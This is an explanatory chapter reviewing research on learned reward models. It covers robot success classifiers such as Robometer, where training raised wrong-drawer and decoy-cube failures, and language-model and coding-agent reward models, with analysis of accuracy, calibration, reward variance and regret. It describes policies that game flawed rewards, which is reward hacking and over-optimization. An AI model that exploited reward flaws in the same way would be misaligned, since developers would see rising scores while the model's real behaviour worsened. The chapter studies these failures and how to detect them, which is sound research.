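Training a new classifier for every task is laborious, so researchers have built reward models that use the instruction as well as the video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which process images and text, to score a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short. On 2,831 test episodes with human-checked labels, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by an average of 0.665 points, the smallest error among 22 models.

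Lee and colleagues also give the best evidence for trusting held-out accuracy. They trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and the correlation between a model's held-out accuracy and the policy's final performance was 0.83. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward-8B raised success from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another. Rewards from a person raised success to 75% and 90%, respectively.

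In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on over a million recordings. It predicts progress and success for one recording and can judge which of two recordings better fits an instruction. To make the score depend on the instruction, they also trained it on videos of one task paired with the instruction for another. In a test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, while training with the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. The researchers attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

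### More successes and more wrong drawers

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, found the same fault in Robometer. In its main experiment, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A *wrong-object failure* occurs when the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.

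The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short series of movements. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations, without any learned reward, then fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction, and its predicted probability of success was the reward. In control runs, the reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The simulator recorded the true outcome of every attempt, but these outcomes were not given to Robometer.

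Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals that account for variation between training runs and between test attempts.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
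| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Training on true completion raised success without a clear change in wrong-object failures, while training on either learned reward raised both. Training on Robometer increased wrong-object failures by 9.2 points (± 3.8) more than training on true completion did. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results. Wrong-object failures rose more in all eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight completion runs, so chance differences between runs are very unlikely to explain this result.

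The published recipe rewards predicted progress at each step and ends the attempt when Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but in only 73% of real successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot with a matching cabinet, without further training. They ran 120 trials with the initial policy and 120 for each reward, split among three trained policies. The wrong-object rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with true completion. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but 120 trials are too few to establish the Robometer gain.

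Whether Robometer's training did harm depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a wrong-object failure −c, the training changed the average value of an attempt in simulation by 0.102 − 0.109c, which is negative if c is more than about 0.94. With the rates from the physical robot, the threshold is about 0.42. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see an improvement in both settings.

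These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and the policy's performance on the requested task, because success rose here too. But a developer can't tell from that correlation which kinds of failure will become more common.

### How an AUROC of 0.85 hid the fault

On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. This test was more demanding than most held-out evaluations because the attempts came from the policy about to be trained. All the attempts also had the same task and drawer layout so, unlike in the earlier examples of pooled data, the AUROC wasn't high merely because some situations were easier than others. The problem was the mix of failures.

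Every success–failure pair that counts towards the AUROC contains either a wrong-object failure or some other failure, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures),

where each AUROC compares successes with the failures named and λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The 512 attempts consisted of 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures, which is barely better than chance, and 0.914 against the others:

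0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.76. In general, the ranking of wrong-object failures can change the overall AUROC by at most λ. The less often the initial policy makes a type of mistake, the less the overall AUROC measures how the reward scores that mistake.

Luo and colleagues found a partial reversal of this kind in a second study, which used another drawer layout and started from a policy already trained with both learned rewards, called the warm start. Across 20,992 attempts by the warm start and its fine-tuned versions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 for successes against all failures but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures, which it usually scored higher than successes.

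To find the cause, the researchers kept the video frames of 3,584 attempts and changed only the instruction. When the new instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer recognizes the type of task. When the new instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer, originally wrong-object failures, averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, but by a smaller margin.

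Both models had trained on mismatched videos and instructions, but evidently too few of those examples required telling one drawer from another. In Robometer's training data, the mismatched video comes from a different task, so the model can often reject it because the action or the scene is wrong. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

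### Which outcomes become more frequent

The increase in wrong-object failures depends on how the classifier scores both successes and wrong-object failures relative to everything else the policy does. Near-chance ranking between the two doesn't explain the increase.

Fine-tuning methods often try to raise the reward without moving too far from the initial policy. A standard way to express this is to maximize

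E[r] − β × KL(p, p₀),

where r is the reward of an attempt, p₀ and p are the probabilities of each attempt before and after training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) under the new policy. A smaller β allows the policy to change more. To find the best p, define p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z for each attempt x, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting r = β × log(Z × p*/p₀) turns the objective into

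β × log Z − β × KL(p, p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p*. The best policy is therefore p*, which gives each attempt a new probability proportional to its old probability times the exponentiated reward.

The probability of an outcome is the sum over all attempts with that outcome. If we write k for 1/β and differentiate the logarithm of this probability with respect to k, we get

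growth rate of an outcome = average reward of attempts with that outcome − average reward of all attempts.

Both averages are taken under the policy at the current value of k, and at k = 0 this is the initial policy. An outcome therefore becomes more frequent whenever its average score is above the overall average, even if it scores lower than success. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts that both successes and wrong-object failures will become more frequent.

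In this hypothetical example, all attempts with the same outcome get the same score. Initially, 20% of attempts succeed and score 0.65, 15% are wrong-object failures, and 65% are other failures and score 0.15. The table shows the shares of successes and wrong-object failures for two different scores given to wrong-object failures.

| k = 1/β | Success, if wrong object scores 0.60 | Wrong object, at 0.60 | Success, if wrong object scores 0.70 | Wrong object, at 0.70 |
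|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 35% | 24% | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 45% | 43% |
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

For instance, at k = 2 and a wrong-object score of 0.60, the weights are 0.20 × e^1.3 = 0.73 for success, 0.15 × e^1.2 = 0.50 for wrong-object failures and 0.65 × e^0.3 = 0.88 for other failures. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.11, gives shares of 35%, 24% and 42%.

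When wrong-object failures score 0.60, they become more than twice as common, even though successes always score higher. They start to decline only when the overall average score passes 0.60. By then, nearly all the low-scoring failures have disappeared, and successes can become more common only by replacing wrong-object failures. In the real drawer experiment, the average score rose from 0.32 to about 0.46, so training stopped well before this point.

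With a score of 0.70, success at first rises almost as quickly as before, but then it falls. This is over-optimization, in which the scorer's output keeps rising while the true return drops.

Individual attempts show the same shift away from low-scoring failures. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from the same starting conditions, before and after Robometer training from the warm start. Failures other than wrong-object ones became successes in 302 pairs and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 attempts changed in the opposite direction.

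PPO doesn't compute this ideal policy and can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed, so the formula is only approximate for full fine-tuning. When the researchers reweighted the initial drawer attempts to match the rise in Robometer's score, they predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs.

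The formula fits better in a simpler experiment, where training changed only how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise sequences. Over 26 sets of test results, each from a single training run, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Some of these runs also reached the stage at which success falls. In the two runs that used GRPO with Robometer as the reward, successes on the drawer task fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

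In these simpler experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 29 cases. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that scores the similarity between the final image and the instruction.

### Predictions before training

The growth rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions with it before any training. In their second task, the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies beside the target cube. In a wrong-object failure, the robot stacks the decoy instead.

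The initial policy mostly picks a cube by its position, not its colour. If training makes it favour one position, it will stack one cube more often and the other less often. The rule therefore has to compare the scores of target and decoy stacks with each other instead of with the average over all attempts. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. With the near-red decoy, the cube's position affected the score more than which cube the robot had used.

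The researchers made one prediction for each of three placements and then trained three policies in each.

| Placement | Score of decoy stacks | Score of target stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
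| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first placement, training on true success eliminated the decoy stacks, so the difference between the rewards was 68.8 points (± 8.1). In the other two, training with Robometer also eliminated them and raised success to 88% and 84%. Whether Robometer was harmful or useful depended on which cube was in which position.

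The third placement is the most informative test because it has the same near-red decoy in the same position as the first. Training with both decoys moved the policy away from the second position altogether, although one would again expect an increase from the near-red decoy alone. This happened because the policy makes much the same choice of position for both decoys, and stacks with the blue one scored only 0.17 on average.

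### A check on the initial policy

This suggests that developers can check a reward model before training by running the initial policy, labeling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring every attempt with the model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more frequent. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, while a single training run took 5,040. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. In the physical trials of the initial drawer policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, while the average for all trials was 0.10.

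The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it to full fine-tuning, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The nine studies cover only two tasks, and several share the same initial policy, so they are not nine independent tests. Success–failure accuracy would have been a poor substitute for the check. Across the simpler drawer runs with Robometer, the amount by which wrong-object failures outscored the average correlated at 0.80 with how much those failures later increased, while the initial AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10.

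To use the check correctly, developers have to know which outcomes compete. If the researchers had compared decoy stacks with the average of all attempts, as they did on the drawer task, they would have flagged all three stacking placements, including the two safe ones. The averages in those two were 0.34 and 0.30, well below the scores of the decoy stacks. The researchers avoided these false alarms because they had noticed that the initial policy chose by position. Developers also have to think of the relevant failure in advance, because an outcome without its own label is grouped with the other failures.

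### Removing credit for the wrong object

Gentler training limited the damage in the planning experiments, but here it only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. In the warm-start study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds and 3.8 points after 40, while success had risen by 1.1 and 8.4 points. Every checkpoint with a gain in success also had more wrong-object failures.

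Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, put every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, and rendered the frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, that drawer now looks untouched, so moving it doesn't raise the score. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

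Training three drawer policies on the re-rendered reward raised their success rate by 14.1 points (± 4.1) and changed their wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points (± 3.7), about the same as with true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had a wrong-object rate of 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

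Control runs support the explanation, because wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks when the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. This failed on the drawer task because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training reduced successes to 25. Subtracting Robometer's score for the instruction to open the top drawer didn't help either, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

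Re-rendering requires a list of the objects that the instruction names and a simulator that can restore past states. It can't correct Robometer's errors about the named object. It also hides side effects, because an attempt that opens both drawers looks the same as one that opens only the middle drawer. It would work poorly for tasks in which the robot must first move an unnamed object out of the way.

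A small classifier trained only for the drawer task also avoided the fault. Luo and colleagues fitted this logistic model to 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, most of them from policies trained during development. This resembles the early remedy of adding the policy's own states to the training data, but each attempt keeps its true label instead of automatically counting as a failure. The classifier gave the warm start's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. In six training runs with this classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points (± 3.6) and wrong-object failures changed by −1.2 (± 2.6). Robometer raised success by 8.4 points from the same starting policy, and multiplying its score by the classifier's was not measurably better than using the classifier alone.

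## Language-model reward models: equal accuracy, unequal training results

The success classifiers in the previous section classified whether a robot had done what it was told. Many requests to a language model have no such clear test of success, so developers train a *reward model* on people's preferences. They train it the same way as the robot planner's scorer, except that it takes a prompt and a complete answer as input, and each training pair consists of a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

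Developers can then use the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of N answers from a language model (best-of-N selection), or as the reward in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). RLHF trains the language model with an algorithm such as PPO, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the language model as it was before RLHF.

A reward model's held-out accuracy is usually the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so this accuracy already measures within-state ranking. Reward models with the same accuracy can still produce different training results, because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. The test answers may also differ from the ones the policy writes, especially after training has changed the policy.

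### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

There is no formula for the true human reward, so *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model in its place. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect scorers, which gave 90 combinations.

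For each combination, they measured how often the scorer agreed with the true reward on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. They then optimized the 8B language model against the scorer, once by best-of-N and once by PPO without a KL penalty. They divided each gain in true reward by the gain from optimizing the true reward directly with the same settings.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure of policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate it, but correlations of this size still leave room for large differences between policies whose scorers are equally accurate. The researchers also ranked the policies and averaged 1/rank for the one from the most accurate scorer, which gave 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if that policy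 always came first, 0.5 if it always came second, and 0.31 if the policy were picked at random from the nine.

These ten reward models differed only in label noise. Reward models from different developers also differ in design and training data, so their accuracy may predict less about training results.

How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on the test data. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, policy quality had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompts. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even when both were measured on mathematics, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also affects results on the others.

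The quality of the test answers also mattered. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the scorer has to correctly judge answers that are better than those the initial policy usually writes. Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

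### What accuracy predicts when errors are only noise

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if each score were the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. They solved their equation numerically, but the formula for the chance of a correct order from the first section gives an exact answer. If c is the accuracy, the correlation between score and true reward is sin(π(c − 1/2)). For each point of score gained through selection, the expected gain in true reward is the square of this correlation:

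true gain per point of score = sin²(π(c − 1/2)).

This is 0.21 points at 65% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. As before, independent noise reduces the benefit but does no harm.

The experiments did not always follow this curve. When the reward model with no flipped labels served as the truth, stronger best-of-N selection caused almost no drop in true reward. When the model with 15% flipped labels served as the truth, true reward eventually fell with nearly every scorer, even though some were about as accurate as scorers in the first case. Independent noise can't produce such a decline, so the scorers must have overrated some kinds of bad answers, as in the robot experiments. Which scorers would do this could not be predicted from their accuracy.

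### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) goes further, claiming that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The experiments used three sizes of the T5 language model (small, base and large) and the QA-FEEDBACK dataset, in which the model writes long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness.

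Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy by training the reward models for different numbers of steps, from 2 to several thousand. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained policies with PPO and stopped a run if the policy moved too far from the reference policy. On all three tasks and at all three model sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

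The evidence for this is weak. Three other reward models evaluated the final policies, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were hardly better than those of the most accurate reward models in the experiment. The listed settings include only one random seed, and the results are shown as surface plots without error bars.

Picking the best of many runs also makes the paradox more likely to appear. If accuracy made no difference and the researchers compared ten reward models on a task, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and the best policy would usually come from a model of intermediate accuracy. The result therefore suggests that higher accuracy did not reliably help in this range, but it doesn't establish that it did harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one family of language models and one reward-model architecture.

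### Two verifiers that select equally well

Coding agents show the contrast more clearly. An agent receives a bug report, reads and edits files over many steps, and produces a patch. Unit tests can check the patch, but many are too narrow or have little to do with the reported bug. A *verifier* is a reward model that reads the whole attempt and estimates the probability that it fixed the bug.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, compared two verifiers, A and B, each trained on 20,000 attempts. They tested verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, with 32 attempts at each. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt raised the share of solved faults by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. But when they used the verifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning, A led to steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

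A's AUROC was 0.095 higher than B's. A was also better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the real success rates. For example, if a verifier gives a score of 0.9 to attempts that succeed only 60% of the time, its calibration error for that group is 0.3. Shum and colleagues averaged such errors over ten score ranges, and A's average was a third of B's.

Best-of-N depends only on which attempt scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score. In this hypothetical example, both verifiers would select a correct attempt under best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, each attempt's training credit is its score minus the average of the four scores.

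| Attempt | Score from first verifier | Credit | Score from second verifier | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.275 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.1 | −0.525 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.175 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.075 |

Training with the second verifier makes both wrong attempts more likely and one of the correct attempts less likely. The credits for the two correct attempts add up to −0.25, so on balance training moves the policy toward wrong answers.

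Shum and colleagues conclude that both AUROC and calibration matter for reinforcement learning, but their comparison doesn't separate their effects. The verifiers were also trained on different data. A's training set had two successful attempts for every failure and came from several agents and data sources. B's had one success for every four failures and came from one data source, and Claude Sonnet 4 generated all its attempts, not the Qwen models used in the experiments.

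Poor calibration alone is an unlikely cause of the collapse. The training algorithm that Shum and colleagues describe, like GRPO, standardizes rewards across all attempts at the same fault. A verifier that gave every success 0.3 and every failure 0.1 would be badly calibrated, but after standardization its rewards would match those of a perfect verifier. Shum and colleagues' theoretical argument for calibration omits this step. They also state that miscalibration always makes the updates noisier, but halving every score of a calibrated verifier would make it miscalibrated and reduce the variance of the updates to a quarter. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error had almost no correlation with policy quality (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO).

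AUROC is a more relevant measure, but Shum and colleagues calculate it over all 16,000 attempts, so it mostly compares attempts at different faults, whereas reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same fault. They also plotted the scores of all 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen faults. A gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped. The most direct explanation for the collapse would be that B ranks attempts at the same fault poorly.

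Verifiers with almost the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how well they select attempts. On attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier verifier called SWE-Gym had an AUROC of 0.776 and the final SWE-RM verifier had 0.783. Selection from 32 attempts solved 51.2% of the faults with SWE-Gym and 62.0% with SWE-RM, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. One likely reason is that SWE-Gym can read only 32,000 tokens, and many attempts are longer. Shum and colleagues varied this limit for their own verifiers. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the verifiers could score only 12.5% of attempts, and a correct attempt without a score can't be selected. Selection solved 67.4% of the faults with this limit and 74.4% with a limit of 256,000 tokens.

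When the reward model was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unusual failed attempts that received very high scores.

SWE-RM, trained on about 100,000 attempts, was useful as a reward. An agent trained with unit tests alone solved 51.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained with SWE-RM's score added to the test result solved 54.8%. The table shows results on four other benchmarks, including those from training with a poorly calibrated verifier that had similar best-of-N results to SWE-RM but a lower AUROC.

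| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated verifier was trained on only 5,000 attempts, so again calibration was not the only difference. The agent trained with it scored about half to two-thirds as high as the agent trained on unit tests alone. A developer relying on best-of-N results would not have expected this lower score.

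### The right order with almost no difference in score

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

The simplest case is a policy that can give only two answers to a prompt. It gives the good answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where training adjusts θ. This is a softmax policy, the standard way for a language model to turn its internal scores into probabilities. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the good answer minus its score for the bad one, r_bad. The expected reward is then

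J = r_bad + pΔ.

Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the gradient that training follows is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)Δ.

The reward model orders the two answers correctly whenever Δ is positive, so its accuracy is 100% whether Δ is 1 or 0.0001. But the gradient is proportional to Δ. The variance of the reward under this policy is p(1 − p)Δ², so the gradient equals √(p(1 − p)) times the standard deviation of the reward.

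To find the training time, suppose θ changes at a rate equal to the gradient. Dividing dθ by this rate and integrating gives

t = (1/Δ) ∫ dθ / (p(1 − p)) = (1/Δ) [2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)].

As p rises from 50% to 90%, θ goes from 0 to ln 9, so t is 13.3/Δ. This is 13.3 units of time if Δ is 1 and 1,330 if Δ is 0.01.

Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models in general. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores across the initial policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The training time needed for any fixed gain in expected reward is at least a constant divided by the cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This limit applies to both the true reward and the learned one.

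They also show that an inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate reward model can. Their example gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others and puts every other pair in the wrong order. Ten possible answers make 45 pairs, and only the 9 that include the good answer are in the right order, so the accuracy is 20%. The policy still learns the good answer quickly if it already writes that answer often enough. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer. In practice, the policy would have to sample the good answer before it could learn from it.

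Suppose the same reward model were used to choose the best of four answers, and the policy wrote the good answer 1% of the time. About 96% of the time, none of the four would be the good answer. Best-of-N would then return the worst of them, because the reward model ranks all the other answers in reverse.

### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM. Some pairs contained answers from the initial policy, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward, which kept the answers in the same order but brought their scores closer together. They put all the rewards on the same scale before training.

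| Reward | Variance for the initial policy | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

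Six models are very few for such correlations, and one of them was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship with accuracy can differ for other sets of reward models.

For about the first two passes, training on some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under a learned reward model than under the true reward, and it could fall. Low reward variance by itself only slows training. Training can make the policy worse only if the reward model scores some worse answers above better ones.

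Of the five trained reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback answers had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers and the lowest on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on answers from the model to be optimized. Doing so slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and policy quality for PPO (from 0.61 to 0.65) but lowered it for best-of-N (from 0.75 to 0.64). The two results may be compatible, because Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in label noise, which should lower accuracy on all kinds of answers together. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different kinds of answers, so a reward model could be accurate on one kind and inaccurate on another.

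Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a reward model that clearly separates one policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce the largest gain in true reward.

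Differences in reward variance could also explain some of the accuracy paradox. On the relevance and completeness tasks, Chen and colleagues found that rewards from the best-performing reward model varied more during training than those from the most accurate one. On factuality they varied less, so variance can't be the whole explanation. Variation over the course of training also differs somewhat from variation among answers to one prompt.

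### Rescaling rewards

An obvious remedy for low variance is to multiply all rewards by a constant. In the two-answer example, multiplying by 100 turns a Δ of 0.01 into 1 and removes the delay. This has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. If there is a KL penalty, it also becomes 100 times weaker relative to the rewards.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. Razin and colleagues warn that when the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise may dominate the estimate, and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern of results. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt or training the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, but leave open how best to increase the variance.

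Rescaling also can't change the relative sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores. Suppose the model gives two common answers scores of 0.51 and 0.50, and a very rare, terrible answer a score of −1. Multiplying by 100 widens the gap between the common answers to 1 point, but it also puts the rare answer about 150 points below them, so training makes a huge update whenever the policy writes it. Under GRPO, multiplying all rewards by a constant has no effect, because the normalization cancels it.

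Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the compressed reward that was so slow in reinforcement learning would select the same answers as the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N, because it picks the answer with the highest true reward among the N.

### Low average error and poor data coverage

Developers can't achieve perfect accuracy on every possible answer, so they rely on a low average error on a dataset. Wen and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret." Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best policy.

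Suppose a reward model gives one bad answer a score of 1 when its true value is 0, and scores every other answer correctly. The best of the other answers is worth 0.9. If the bad answer makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the score always writes the bad answer, so its regret is 0.9. If the bad answer made up 10% of the data, the average error would be 0.1 and the fault would be much easier to notice.

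The general relationship depends on *data coverage*, which is how well the data represent the answers that the policies write. Let ε be the average size of the error on the data. Let C be the largest factor by which either the trained policy or the truly best policy is more likely to write an answer than the data are to contain it. The average error on either policy's answers is then at most Cε. The trained policy has at least as high an expected score as the best policy, so it can be truly worse only if the reward model overrates the trained policy's answers or underrates the best policy's. Adding these two errors gives

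regret ≤ 2Cε.

In the example, C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, so the limit on regret is 2, which guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 with the same coverage would require an average error of 0.00005 or less.

In best-of-N, C is at most N if the data consist of answers from the policy that generates the candidates. This is because an answer can win only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single draw. With 16 candidates, choosing by the learned score loses at most 32ε on average compared with choosing from the same candidates by the true reward.

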